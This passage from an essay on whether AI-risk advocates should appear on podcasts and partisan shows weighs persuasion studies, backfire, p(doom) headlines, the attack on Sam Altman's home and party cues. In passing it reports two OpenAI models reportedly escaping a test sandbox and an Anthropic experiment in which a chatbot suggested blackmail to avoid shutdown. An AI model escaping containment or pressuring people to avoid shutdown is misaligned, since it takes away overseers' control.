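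The size of the effect is harder to believe. In the listening data, which cover 2022 to 2025, an event raised the share of young men who played something of Rogan's on a given day by about half a percentage point. Over the 150 days that Ash and colleagues counted, this adds up to less than one extra day of listening per young man. Either a few of them became devoted listeners and changed their votes, or the events also influenced voting in some other way. The study is about the host's politics, which regular listeners heard repeatedly, so it provides little evidence about a guest who visits once, except that a guest who convinces Rogan might achieve more than one who convinces his listeners directly.

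Comparisons of listeners with non-listeners are much weaker evidence. *From Punchlines to Politics* (2025) compares exposure to Rogan's show with voting in 2024 among 1,600 survey respondents, but people who already liked Trump may have been more drawn to the show. *Did Podcasts Help Trump Win Young Men?* (2026), which draws on 36,659 podcast episodes, suggests that audiences divide more by taste for masculine or feminine entertainment than by ideology. If so, Rogan's audience would include more undecided people than his reputation implies, though this does not show that a guest could persuade them. Comments under an interview, such as those on Ezra Klein's conversation with Yudkowsky, are even weaker evidence because very few listeners write them.

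Based on the experiments, the best guess is that a single interview has a small positive effect. Following five creators for months moved opinion by the equivalent of about four percentage points, so a two-point shift lasting several weeks would be a good result for one appearance by a guest the audience doesn't know.

### Backfire and organised opposition

Some people would decline such invitations for fear that listeners will end up more opposed to the argument than before. Psychologists call this backfire, and the idea became popular after Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010 that correcting a political falsehood sometimes strengthened belief in it. Nyhan later argued that people had made far too much of the finding. His 2021 review, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, concluded that corrections usually make beliefs at least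 somewhat more accurate. But the improvement usually fades, or politicians and the media drown it out.

The Fox News experiment was a strong test of whether unwelcome coverage backfires, because it gave committed partisans weeks of it. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 paper, reports that the viewers learned from CNN and became more moderate on the subjects it covered. In *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a related kind of hardening. They let almost 9,000 people choose videos on an imitation of YouTube and gave some of them more partisan recommendations, which had no detectable polarising effect in the short term.

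This is good evidence that backfire is uncommon, but it doesn't rule it out. An average can hide a minority who move the other way. Broockman and Kalla's participants had agreed to watch another channel, and the viewers most likely to take offence may have refused. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a prediction that everyone might die, which is stranger and more frightening than a news report about postal voting. In a contested interview, the other speaker may also turn listeners against the message, as when science deniers lowered support for vaccination in experiments by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch.

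Even so, there is little evidence that one interview would turn an average audience against the argument. Most listeners will more likely keep their views, as 61% of the Harvard participants did, or forget what they heard. A guest who comes across badly could also lose listeners' respect without changing their opinion of AI, and a survey about AI would not measure that.

Companies that fear regulation, and others who never heard the podcast, can still organise against the cause, but this is a different process from backfire. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points to several super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, whose founders want to elect legislators inclined to avoid regulating AI. Publicity for AI safety may encourage such spending by making regulation look more likely. But companies have financial reasons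 to oppose regulation anyway, and nobody has shown that podcast appearances caused any of this spending.

Listeners turning against the message and organised opposition to the policy call for different precautions. If listeners turned against the message, a guest could try a different argument or a different show. Changing the wording would do much less about an opponent who objects to the policy. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that campaigns about everyday harms could provoke the same industries, which might then dismiss concern about AI as a moral panic. So organised opposition is a weak reason to talk about jobs instead of extinction, or to refuse an invitation, unless the advocate also means to give up on regulation.

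### Whether extinction is the wrong message

Trippenbach and colleagues want a public movement for AI regulation but think that talk of extinction cannot create one. They argue that reminders of death provoke defensiveness in people, who then avoid the message or cling harder to their existing beliefs. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress sound unrealistic, and that people engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. Few listeners have experienced anything like an AI takeover, but many have a job or a child that AI could affect.

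They add that three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. Concern about losing control of AI had stayed around 60% in several polls, and Google searches for "AI extinction" had remained very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

A study in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Overall, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth.

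This method forces a ranking, so it shows which message people prefer but not whether any message changes their minds. Someone who did not care about AI would still have to pick a favourite, and someone alarmed by all six themes would still have to call one message in each set the least compelling, so a theme can come last and still persuade. Reactions to a sentence on a screen are also a poor guide to reactions to a long interview, in which a guest has time to explain an unfamiliar danger step by step. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological reasons are inferred from other subjects. Nobody has shown experimentally that fear of death makes people reject warnings about AI.

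Newer figures count against part of the argument, and many people evidently do take in the message. Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing public concern about existential risk, but since then the share of Americans who think of AI when asked about extinction has risen from 24% to 34%. The 73% in the Quinnipiac poll is also higher than their 60%, but the questions differ, so the two figures should not be read as a trend. The Harvard newcomers who completed both surveys did not become defensive.

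The claim about mobilisation is better supported, because none of these figures measures action. Someone can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival and never contact a legislator. Chmel and colleagues found the same gap between opinion and action in their experiment, although turnout in 2024 was already so high that it had little room to rise. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. If that ranking still holds, an advocate's main difficulty is getting people to care more about AI than about other problems.

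Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with what people already care about and working towards rules that would also reduce the larger danger. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to mandatory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it could equally lead only to an age limit. Someone who thinks, as MIRI does, that only a halt to AI development will prevent extinction would gain little from that outcome.

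A guest on a long podcast has less need to choose between messages than someone writing a slogan. The guest can begin with the listener's job, explain that companies are trying to build systems that do every job better than people, and then ask who would control such systems. This follows the order of topics in Trippenbach and colleagues and still includes extinction. Nobody has tested whether it works better than starting with the claim that everyone will die.

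### A test for one episode

An advocacy group could measure the effect of a single episode with a fairly ordinary experiment. It would recruit people who sometimes listen to the show or to similar ones, and survey them a few weeks in advance on many subjects, including AI, to disguise the survey's purpose. It would then randomly assign each person either the AI interview or another episode of the same show, of similar length, with a guest on an unrelated subject. Both groups would hear the host, so any difference between them would come from the guest and the subject.

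A few questions about each episode would show who had listened. The analysis should still include everyone assigned to an episode, because people who switch off in irritation are the ones a sceptic worries about. About six weeks later, both groups would say whether they supported a particular regulation and how AI ranked among their concerns. They could also be given a chance to act, such as by writing to a legislator or donating part of their payment. A third group could hear the same guest start with jobs, which would directly test the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues.

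Suppose that 35% of the comparison group support the regulation and that the organisers want to be able to detect a rise to 40%. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60] ÷ (0.40 − 0.35)² ≈ 1,470

A study with two groups would need about 2,940 people to complete the follow-up, so it would have to recruit roughly 3,700 if a fifth dropped out. Paying them $15 an hour, as Broockman and Kalla did, to hear an interview as long as Yampolskiy's with Rogan would cost about $124,000, not including the surveys. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend nearly that much every month on its media accelerator.

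A rise of five points is optimistic, since Chmel and colleagues got a smaller shift from months of videos. Detecting a rise of two points would take about 9,000 people in each group. The survey from before the episode might cut the number of people needed by as much as half, because comparing people with their own earlier answers removes some of the random variation.

No affordable trial could settle the closest decisions. The large show in the example needed net persuasion of only about a quarter of a percentage point to beat the specialist one, and detecting an effect that small would take more than half a million people per group. The trial with 1,470 people per group could still test for serious harm. If support came out equal in both groups, the organisers could be fairly confident that the interview had not lowered it by more than about three and a half percentage points.

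## The risk of seeming a crank or an alarmist

When a guest loses listeners' respect, colleagues who had no part in the show may lose some too. The LessWrong post *Please Be Serious* raised this concern after Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in a disastrous paid debate.

### The case against an odd messenger

The post first claims that people judge a cause by whoever speaks for it. This seems fair, since most listeners can't check an argument about superintelligence but can easily form an opinion of the person making it. The post adds that respected people become more selective about whom they appear with as they become better known and their reputation is worth more, so someone who keeps appearing at farcical events loses standing.

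Yudkowsky wore a steampunk-inspired outfit to the debate, did not graduate from high school and, in the author's opinion, is not a charismatic speaker, so a new audience has little reason to trust him. He may not mind, because he thinks humanity is probably doomed anyway. But the author believes people can still do a lot to prevent a catastrophe. If so, reputation matters a great deal, so the author wants Yudkowsky to stick to writing.

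These premises support different remedies. If the problem is Yudkowsky's outfit or farcical appearances, he could dress differently or decline those appearances. Only the claims about his credentials and delivery support a complete withdrawal, and that case depends on who would replace him. A host who can't get him might invite a more persuasive advocate, but might equally invite a critic or drop the subject. A little evidence does support the advice to keep writing, since his *TIME* essay did well in the Existential Risk Observatory's small 2023 survey.

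Several LessWrong users defended Yudkowsky. One compared him with Richard Stallman, the eccentric programmer who campaigned for free software while more conventional people made the same case. On this view, a movement needs different kinds of speakers to reach different audiences. Outsiders who would ignore a conventional professor may listen to another outsider, and those Yudkowsky attracted have been unusually good at spreading his ideas.

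That works best when the audiences are separate. Clips and shows with millions of listeners mix them, so the professor's audience sees the costume too. The post's author made a similar point in reply to someone who thought the debate, with about 17,000 views, was too obscure to matter. Anyone who wants to dismiss Yudkowsky as an unqualified grifter can now use the video, however few people watched it.

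Another defender suspected that polish itself makes people distrustful, because they are fed up with professionals trained to sell nonsense convincingly. The commenter admitted having no proof and called it an empirical question. The author, who comes from Florida, answered that people there would forgive casual clothes but find a costume distracting. An advocacy group could test this fairly cheaply by filming the same short answer twice, once in costume and once in ordinary clothes, and showing each version to a random half of a sample.

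*Please Be Serious* relies instead on a poll in r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of the writer and podcaster Sam Harris. It asked whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of 571 voters, or 53%, said no. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four points, too large to show that a majority of the forum distrusted him. The voters were also self-selected, which could have skewed the result. If those who distrusted him were two-thirds more likely to vote, a forum where only 40% distrusted him would produce the same result. The bias could also run in the opposite direction.

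One reply considered the result a success because nearly half the audience gave such a surprising and alarming claim a serious hearing. The author objected that taking someone seriously requires less than agreeing with them, and that people often take opponents they respect seriously. Both are guessing, because the poll didn't measure how many of the same voters would have taken a different advocate seriously. It also didn't ask what voters had thought before they heard him, so it can't show that his appearances did any harm.

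A guest can seem an alarmist without seeming a crank. Listeners doubt the judgement of a guest they think is a crank, but they may respect one they think is an alarmist and still believe the danger is exaggerated. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He is easy to call an alarmist even though he is hard to dismiss as a crank. Better clothes and credentials don't prevent the charge of alarmism, because the forecast itself prompts it, whoever the speaker is. An advocate could avoid the charge by softening the forecast, but that would mislead the audience if the danger is as great as the advocate believes.

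### Crying wolf

Advocates may come to look like alarmists if the danger arrives later than the public expects. In 2023 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum warned that advocates' publicity might have succeeded too soon. The writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30, but that the public was hearing it was much closer. On this view, by 2028 people would have seen useful products and some limited harms, and the fuss of 2023 would look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on the exhaustion of natural resources, now does to many people. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed, and nobody would want to hear about the danger again when it was actually approaching.

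The writer thought early attention might prove necessary, and did not conclude that advocates should have kept quiet. The writer advised them to say plainly that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and to explain why some decisions can't wait until someone does. They were also advised to stay on good terms with researchers who study AI's present-day harms, because those researchers might later seem to have been right.

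A commenter replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would feel that anyone had raised a false alarm. The writer accepted this as plausible or even likely. Someone else worried that people who benefited from impressive, apparently harmless AI might become less willing to believe in the danger, and might accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful.

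Much had visibly changed by the end of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Their request came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, a sealed testing environment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Some politicians had also changed their tone. Vice President JD Vance had once mocked "hand-wringing about safety", but by the spring of 2026 the administration had grown more worried about AI's dangers, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

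Repeated warnings also don't seem to have made the public stop listening. Lichtenberg counts at least four notable ones from people at the leading companies before Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

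This is better evidence that people are listening than that the warnings are true. Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, because most Americans had turned against new data centres since the winter and 77% were worried about electricity prices. He also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. If some of Coxon's audience came because they were angry about electricity bills, they could leave when the bills stop rising.

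Advocates also risk crying wolf whenever they give a date. The headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, attaches a date to Coxon's warning, and if 2030 passes without a catastrophe, few readers will remember that it said "could". In April 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, complained that extreme predictions about AI "haven't come to fruition".

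Even a well-founded warning about an unlikely disaster will usually look like a false alarm afterwards. Suppose the true chance of extinction within a decade is exactly 10%, roughly Evan Hubinger's estimate. Then there is a 90% chance that humanity will survive to 2036 and critics will say he was wrong. A guest can reduce this problem a little by also predicting something that should happen sooner, such as more models getting out of test environments, so that listeners have something else to judge the warning by.

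### Probabilities and headlines

Advocates often state the danger as a probability, sometimes called a p(doom), and hosts like to ask for one. A *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, which Currier (2025) quotes, opened with him telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing the reporter. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% became the headline of his VladTV interview in June 2026.

Both numbers are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's leaves humanity one chance in 1,000 and Yudkowsky's one in 200, a fivefold difference that no evidence could support. Yampolskiy and Hubinger are much further apart. Yampolskiy's 99.9% means odds of 999 to 1 in favour of doom and Hubinger's 10% means 9 to 1 against it, so their odds differ by a factor of about 9,000. A listener could reasonably conclude that the experts are making the numbers up.

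Some of the gap exists because Hubinger and Yampolskiy are answering different questions. Hubinger's estimate covers about ten years, while Yampolskiy's is about whether anyone can control superintelligence forever. Someone could hold both views if they expected superintelligence to arrive late, or control to fail only after a long time. But a headline has no room for these details, so the public sees two very different answers to what looks like one question.

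The headline of VladTV's *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy* would by itself make Yampolskiy seem a fanatic, but the summary beneath it is so mild that someone who read nothing else would barely notice that he expects extinction. It mentions "potential risks" and superintelligence that may emerge "within the coming decades". It also presents him as wanting a moratorium on certain kinds of research until adequate safety measures exist, which is odd because he thinks such measures are impossible.

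Guests still have decent reasons to give a number. "Probably" and "a serious risk" hide enormous disagreements, and a guest who refuses to answer may look evasive. A probability can make sense for an event that has never happened, though some people object to this. Forecasters regularly give odds on elections and wars that will happen once or not at all. Such a number expresses how strongly someone believes something, but listeners may mistake it for a measurement, like the failure rate of a machine.

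The risk figure an advocate gives can change which policy it supports. A 10% chance of everyone dying might seem enough to justify drastic action, but someone who expected AI to cure most diseases might accept that risk and would never accept a 99% one. An advocate who wants a complete halt therefore has a reason to say that doom is nearly certain, if they believe it. The best compromise is probably to state the condition in the same sentence as the prediction, as in "if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, I expect it to kill us". This is harder to cut into a misleading headline than a bare percentage, and listeners learn what would have to change.

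Stronger wording gets more views, so creators have an incentive to use it even if they don't set out to exaggerate. Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, took off when he changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he took the new word from a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper. The title therefore had some basis, but it moved viewers' attention from the main finding to the most alarming detail. A creator who sees views jump after such a change has good reason to look for a similar detail next time. Spartz has since moved towards stories about how AI could take over, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

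The same incentive probably affects whom hosts invite. An estimate of 99.9% makes a better episode title than Hinton's 10% to 20%, so the public may hear most often from the people with the most extreme estimates. Industry leaders also make startling forecasts. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, recalls that Anthropic's chief executive warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and that Microsoft's AI chief expected it to automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. An advocate who declines every invitation would remove only one of the voices raising alarm.

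### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside the company's headquarters. Prosecutors allege that he carried out the attack, told security guards he wanted to burn the headquarters down and kill everyone inside, and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had tested the evidence by July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing.

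Supporters of the industry blamed AI safety advocates for the attack almost at once. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a White House adviser as saying, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." The investor Garry Tan went furthest in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology and describing the suspect as a member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

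The Philadelphia Inquirer also says that Lehane blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the attack. The remarks Angelo quotes are milder. Lehane said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He criticised both people who promised a life of leisure in beachside homes and the doomers, who he said had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He clearly meant to connect talk with violence, but he did not say in these remarks that a particular argument caused a particular crime. He speaks for a company that was attacked and that doomers want to restrain, so he had reasons both to be frightened and to discredit them.

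Advocates condemned the violence. PauseAI said the suspect had never been a member, though he had joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI, a separate group that protests at company offices, said the suspect had asked in its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that he stopped posting after moderators told him it would.

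The argument that rhetoric can lead to violence does not depend on anyone having called for it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Goldman that anxious young people looking for a purpose can become radicalised when prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent. The movement's opponents are not the only people who worry about this. Well before the attack, Perkins, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that pushing the most extreme account of the danger would lead to terrorism against computing facilities or AI researchers, and that this would also discredit AI safety. Somebody who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone, and that nothing lawful will stop them, may start to see violence as self-defence.

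On the other side, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology by force. Transformer points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. It also argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. A co-founder of Stop AI, which is committed to nonviolence, may be a counterexample. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year.

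The evidence made public so far could fit either account. According to court filings reported in the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, the suspect's writings warned of "impending extinction". Posts on a Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the FBI said in April that it still had work to do on that material. If he wrote the posts, he knew the argument, and it may have given him a target. He might still have been violent without it, especially if he was psychotic. Nobody has shown a link to any podcast.

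Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Some of the violence had little to do with extinction. Angelo describes a separate shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who supported a data centre, where the attacker left a note opposing data centres. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether one more interview about extinction raises the risk of violence. The possibility is still worth considering before an interview, because even a very rare response matters in an audience of millions.

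Declining the interview is a crude precaution, since the argument is already in books, newspapers and other podcasts. A guest has more control over what listeners think the argument calls for. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, over a podcast remark about burning down AI labs, but a guest can easily avoid such remarks. It's harder to avoid leaving frightened listeners with nothing to do. Forlini complained that Coxon hadn't said what people should do about the danger he described. A guest who explains how to support a particular law answers that complaint and gives listeners a reason to think that lawful action could work. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman himself, hours after the attack, wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking for calmer rhetoric.

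### The charge of being a cult

Critics who call the movement a cult usually object to more than its members' oddness. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, argues that powerful people in the AI industry hold something like a religious belief that they will create all-knowing beings that solve humanity's problems. Some hope to upload their minds and merge with these beings. Politicians and journalists accept conclusions that rest on these beliefs, such as the idea that AI will transform everything and people can only adapt, but find the beliefs themselves too bizarre to discuss. As a result, trillions of dollars depend on ideas that hardly anyone has examined in public.

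Much of this criticism doesn't apply to safety advocates, who want to stop companies from building superintelligence. But they share the premise that superintelligence is possible and may be close, which Maréchal regards as hype. On that view, even a guest who is frightened of AI helps companies sell it. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly describes a "futurist eschatology" in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. He also makes a technical argument that agents built on language models have abilities too uneven and limited to become superintelligent on their own. Evidence about AI can settle whether that argument is right, but a prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show whether it is true.

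Other critics care more about how the community behaves. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, says that the circle around Yudkowsky, which set out to teach clear thinking, also fostered abusive experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy. He thinks this history matters because people from that community are now asking the public to trust them about AI. Listeners who can't check the argument about AI have to rely on the judgement of those who make it, so a record of poor judgement is relevant, even though it doesn't make the argument false.

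Another complaint is that the movement hides its concerns about AI from newcomers. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* accuses effective altruists of recruiting people with talk of global poverty and then introducing them to AI doom. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they funded much early AI safety work. The article cites a 2012 comment by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by arguments about existential risk. That comment alone could describe people changing their minds for good reasons. The article also quotes a remark about being "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces", which is more awkward for the movement.

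Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defends the movement against the comparison with religion. It argues that atheists have long looked for meaning and hope in improving the world, and that this isn't sinister. This fairly answers anyone who objects to the hopes themselves, but it doesn't address abuse or secrecy.

Declining invitations would not address most of these complaints and would make the one about secrecy worse. A group that speaks only to sympathetic hosts looks more closed, and more like a cult, than one whose members answer rude questions in public. Transformer cites a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, who themselves named insularity among the field's biggest mistakes. If an unsympathetic host asked about the community's history or funding, the guest could answer openly and separate the claims about AI from the people who first made them. That would not satisfy Duncan,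 who objects to what people did, but a speaker from outside the community would at least not have to defend that conduct.

Refusing invitations might help with a milder criticism than the charge of being a cult. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing systems already need urgent regulation. Turning down some invitations would give those systems more airtime only if hosts used the free slots to discuss them, and a general-interest host may well book a guest who doesn't talk about AI at all.

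## Invitations from partisan hosts

A guest who is likeable and careful with numbers can still do damage by appearing with a partisan host. Many people have no settled view of how the government should regulate AI, and they may form one based on which familiar political figures support or oppose regulation. If they see AI safety advocates only with one party's champions, they may conclude that worrying about AI is that party's position.

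### Party cues

Political scientists call this shortcut a party cue. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy mainly by its content when they did not know who supported it. When Cohen told them which party's legislators were in favour, they sided with their own party, even if that meant liberals backing harsh rules and conservatives backing generous ones. They also believed the content had influenced them more than the party had.

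Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope's 2019 paper used policies that Donald Trump had supported in both liberal and conservative versions at various times. Republicans who learned that Trump backed a policy became more supportive of it, whichever version they saw. Support from the other party can also turn people against a position. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of American news coverage of climate change with polls and found signs that Republicans grew more sceptical after Democratic politicians became prominent in the coverage.

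Experiments that John Bullock published in 2011 are more encouraging. Even a modest amount of information about a policy influenced people at least as much as their party's position did. A guest can give listeners that information in a two-hour interview, but it won't reach people who only see a headline about who interviewed whom.

None of these studies concerned AI, and nobody seems to have tested how an expert's appearance on a partisan's podcast affects opinion. The effect of one interview is probably much smaller, because Cohen's students learned where whole parties stood, and climate change became partisan over many years.

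Net persuasion, the measure used earlier to compare large and small shows, can miss this kind of harm completely. Suppose that 55% of each party supports a law on AI, and that a series of interviews with conservative hosts raises support to 61% among Republicans and lowers it to 49% among Democrats. If the two groups are the same size, average support stays at 55%. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, which usually means votes from both parties, and Democratic senators would now have less reason to vote for the law. Most of the Democrats who changed their minds would never have heard the interviews, but would have seen a clip or read that the guest had appeared.

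### Guests on *War Room*

Several advocates have appeared on Steve Bannon's *War Room*. By early September 2025 Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for the programme, had interviewed Nate Soares about the risk of extinction, and around the same time he interviewed Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico who campaigns against superintelligence. Max Tegmark used the show to discuss his Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Bannon had already signed the statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

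Bannon's reasons differ from his guests'. On an episode that Salon quotes, he said AI developers wanted eternal life because they did not believe in the "Judeo-Christian West", and that they also wanted money and power. Allen told Salon that when Bannon calls transhumanism a blasphemy, Bannon means this more literally than Allen would. Bannon is also in a long feud with Elon Musk and has urged Trump to nationalise Musk's SpaceX, so a guest who agrees with an attack on "the oligarchs" may unknowingly take a side in that feud.

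Soares seems to give much the same warning whatever his audience's politics. On The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now*, he told two of the magazine's staff that the leading companies are on track to build machines smarter than any human at every mental task, and that this would probably end humanity. In November 2025 he was a guest of Rick Wilson, a former Republican strategist and fierce critic of Trump, who promoted the episode (Wilson (2025), in *AI*) as a tour of how humanity might "code itself into extinction".

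### Miller's talk to national conservatives

Miller went further and adapted the argument to his audience. He is a conservative, and he thinks advocates, who mostly lean left, have neglected potential allies in the party that controls the White House and Congress. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, an annual gathering where JD Vance had built his reputation. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked in the administration.

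Miller argued in the talk that superintelligence would ruin five things: human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He covered survival fairly quickly because he had found that many people think extinction too speculative or distant to worry about. He then asked the audience to suppose that humanity survived. In that case, he argued, AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area instead of their parents' values, families would live on welfare because AI had taken every job, and young people would prefer artificial partners to human ones. He compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs without sharing the country's traditions, and called superintelligence a false god.

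He answered the objection that China would build it if America didn't by saying that the two countries were racing off the same cliff, so both would gain by stopping.

Miller thought the talk had gone well, citing good questions from the audience and a lot of interest from conservative media, including Allen's interview. But he didn't survey anyone, and the people who approach a speaker afterwards are usually the interested ones. His experience is better evidence of what holds a conservative audience's attention than of what changes its mind. It does fit Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of messages, in which existential risk did poorly.

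Other coverage focused on the conflict. The Verge reported that Miller called for a "literal holy war" against AI developers and later took the microphone to confront Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Miller told him that the AI industry shared almost no ideas with national conservatism. When excerpts from the article reached the movement's own forums, Effective Altruism Forum users largely ignored them, while LessWrong users argued about them.

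The lines Miller wrote for that audience would be the hardest to defend to a different one. He urged people to ostracise developers of superintelligence and treat them as "traitors to our nation". A listener on the left would probably notice his remarks about immigrants and welfare before any argument about AI. Miller brought up these other causes himself, though people usually worry that a partisan host will drag a guest into them. A less committed speaker could have kept only the sections on work and children, which would make sense to almost anyone.

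### Appearing with the left

Advocates have also appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer whose nonprofit Palisade Research studies how AI could evade human control, appeared in a viral video with Sanders about superhuman AI. In April 2026 Tegmark joined the Sanders panel that Bender and Hanna later mocked. The panel lasted about 75 minutes and included researchers who joined online from China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Tegmark spoke there about what he jokingly called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

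Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including the Chinese scientists, a complaint that had nothing to do with his socialism. Sanders answered that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could sit down with each other. That was a good reply, but an American researcher who had come to talk about extinction might well have had to defend the Chinese scientists' inclusion too. *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* offers a more general defence, from someone whose country had been through a civil war and who advised people to keep talking even to their most bitter enemies.

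Sanders may now do more to make the issue partisan than Bannon does. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, which he combined with a pause on advanced AI. Many senior Democrats were still keeping their distance in August, as the title of Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) suggests. But most Democrats had also rejected his earlier call to stop building data centres, and within a year candidates across the political spectrum were proposing pauses in their own states. In mid-September Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI.

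Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. If more Democrats join Sanders and Warren while Trump holds his position, voters will get opposing cues, as they did on climate change. That would make invitations from conservative hosts more valuable, because advocates would need Republicans to hear the warning from someone other than a Democrat. Sanders seems to have seen this problem. He made his case for a pause in a Fox News op-ed on 1 September, according to The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News*.

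### Recruiting both sides at once

The Future of Life Institute has tried to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Miller, Allen, Yampolskiy and Soares's colleague Malo Bourgon.

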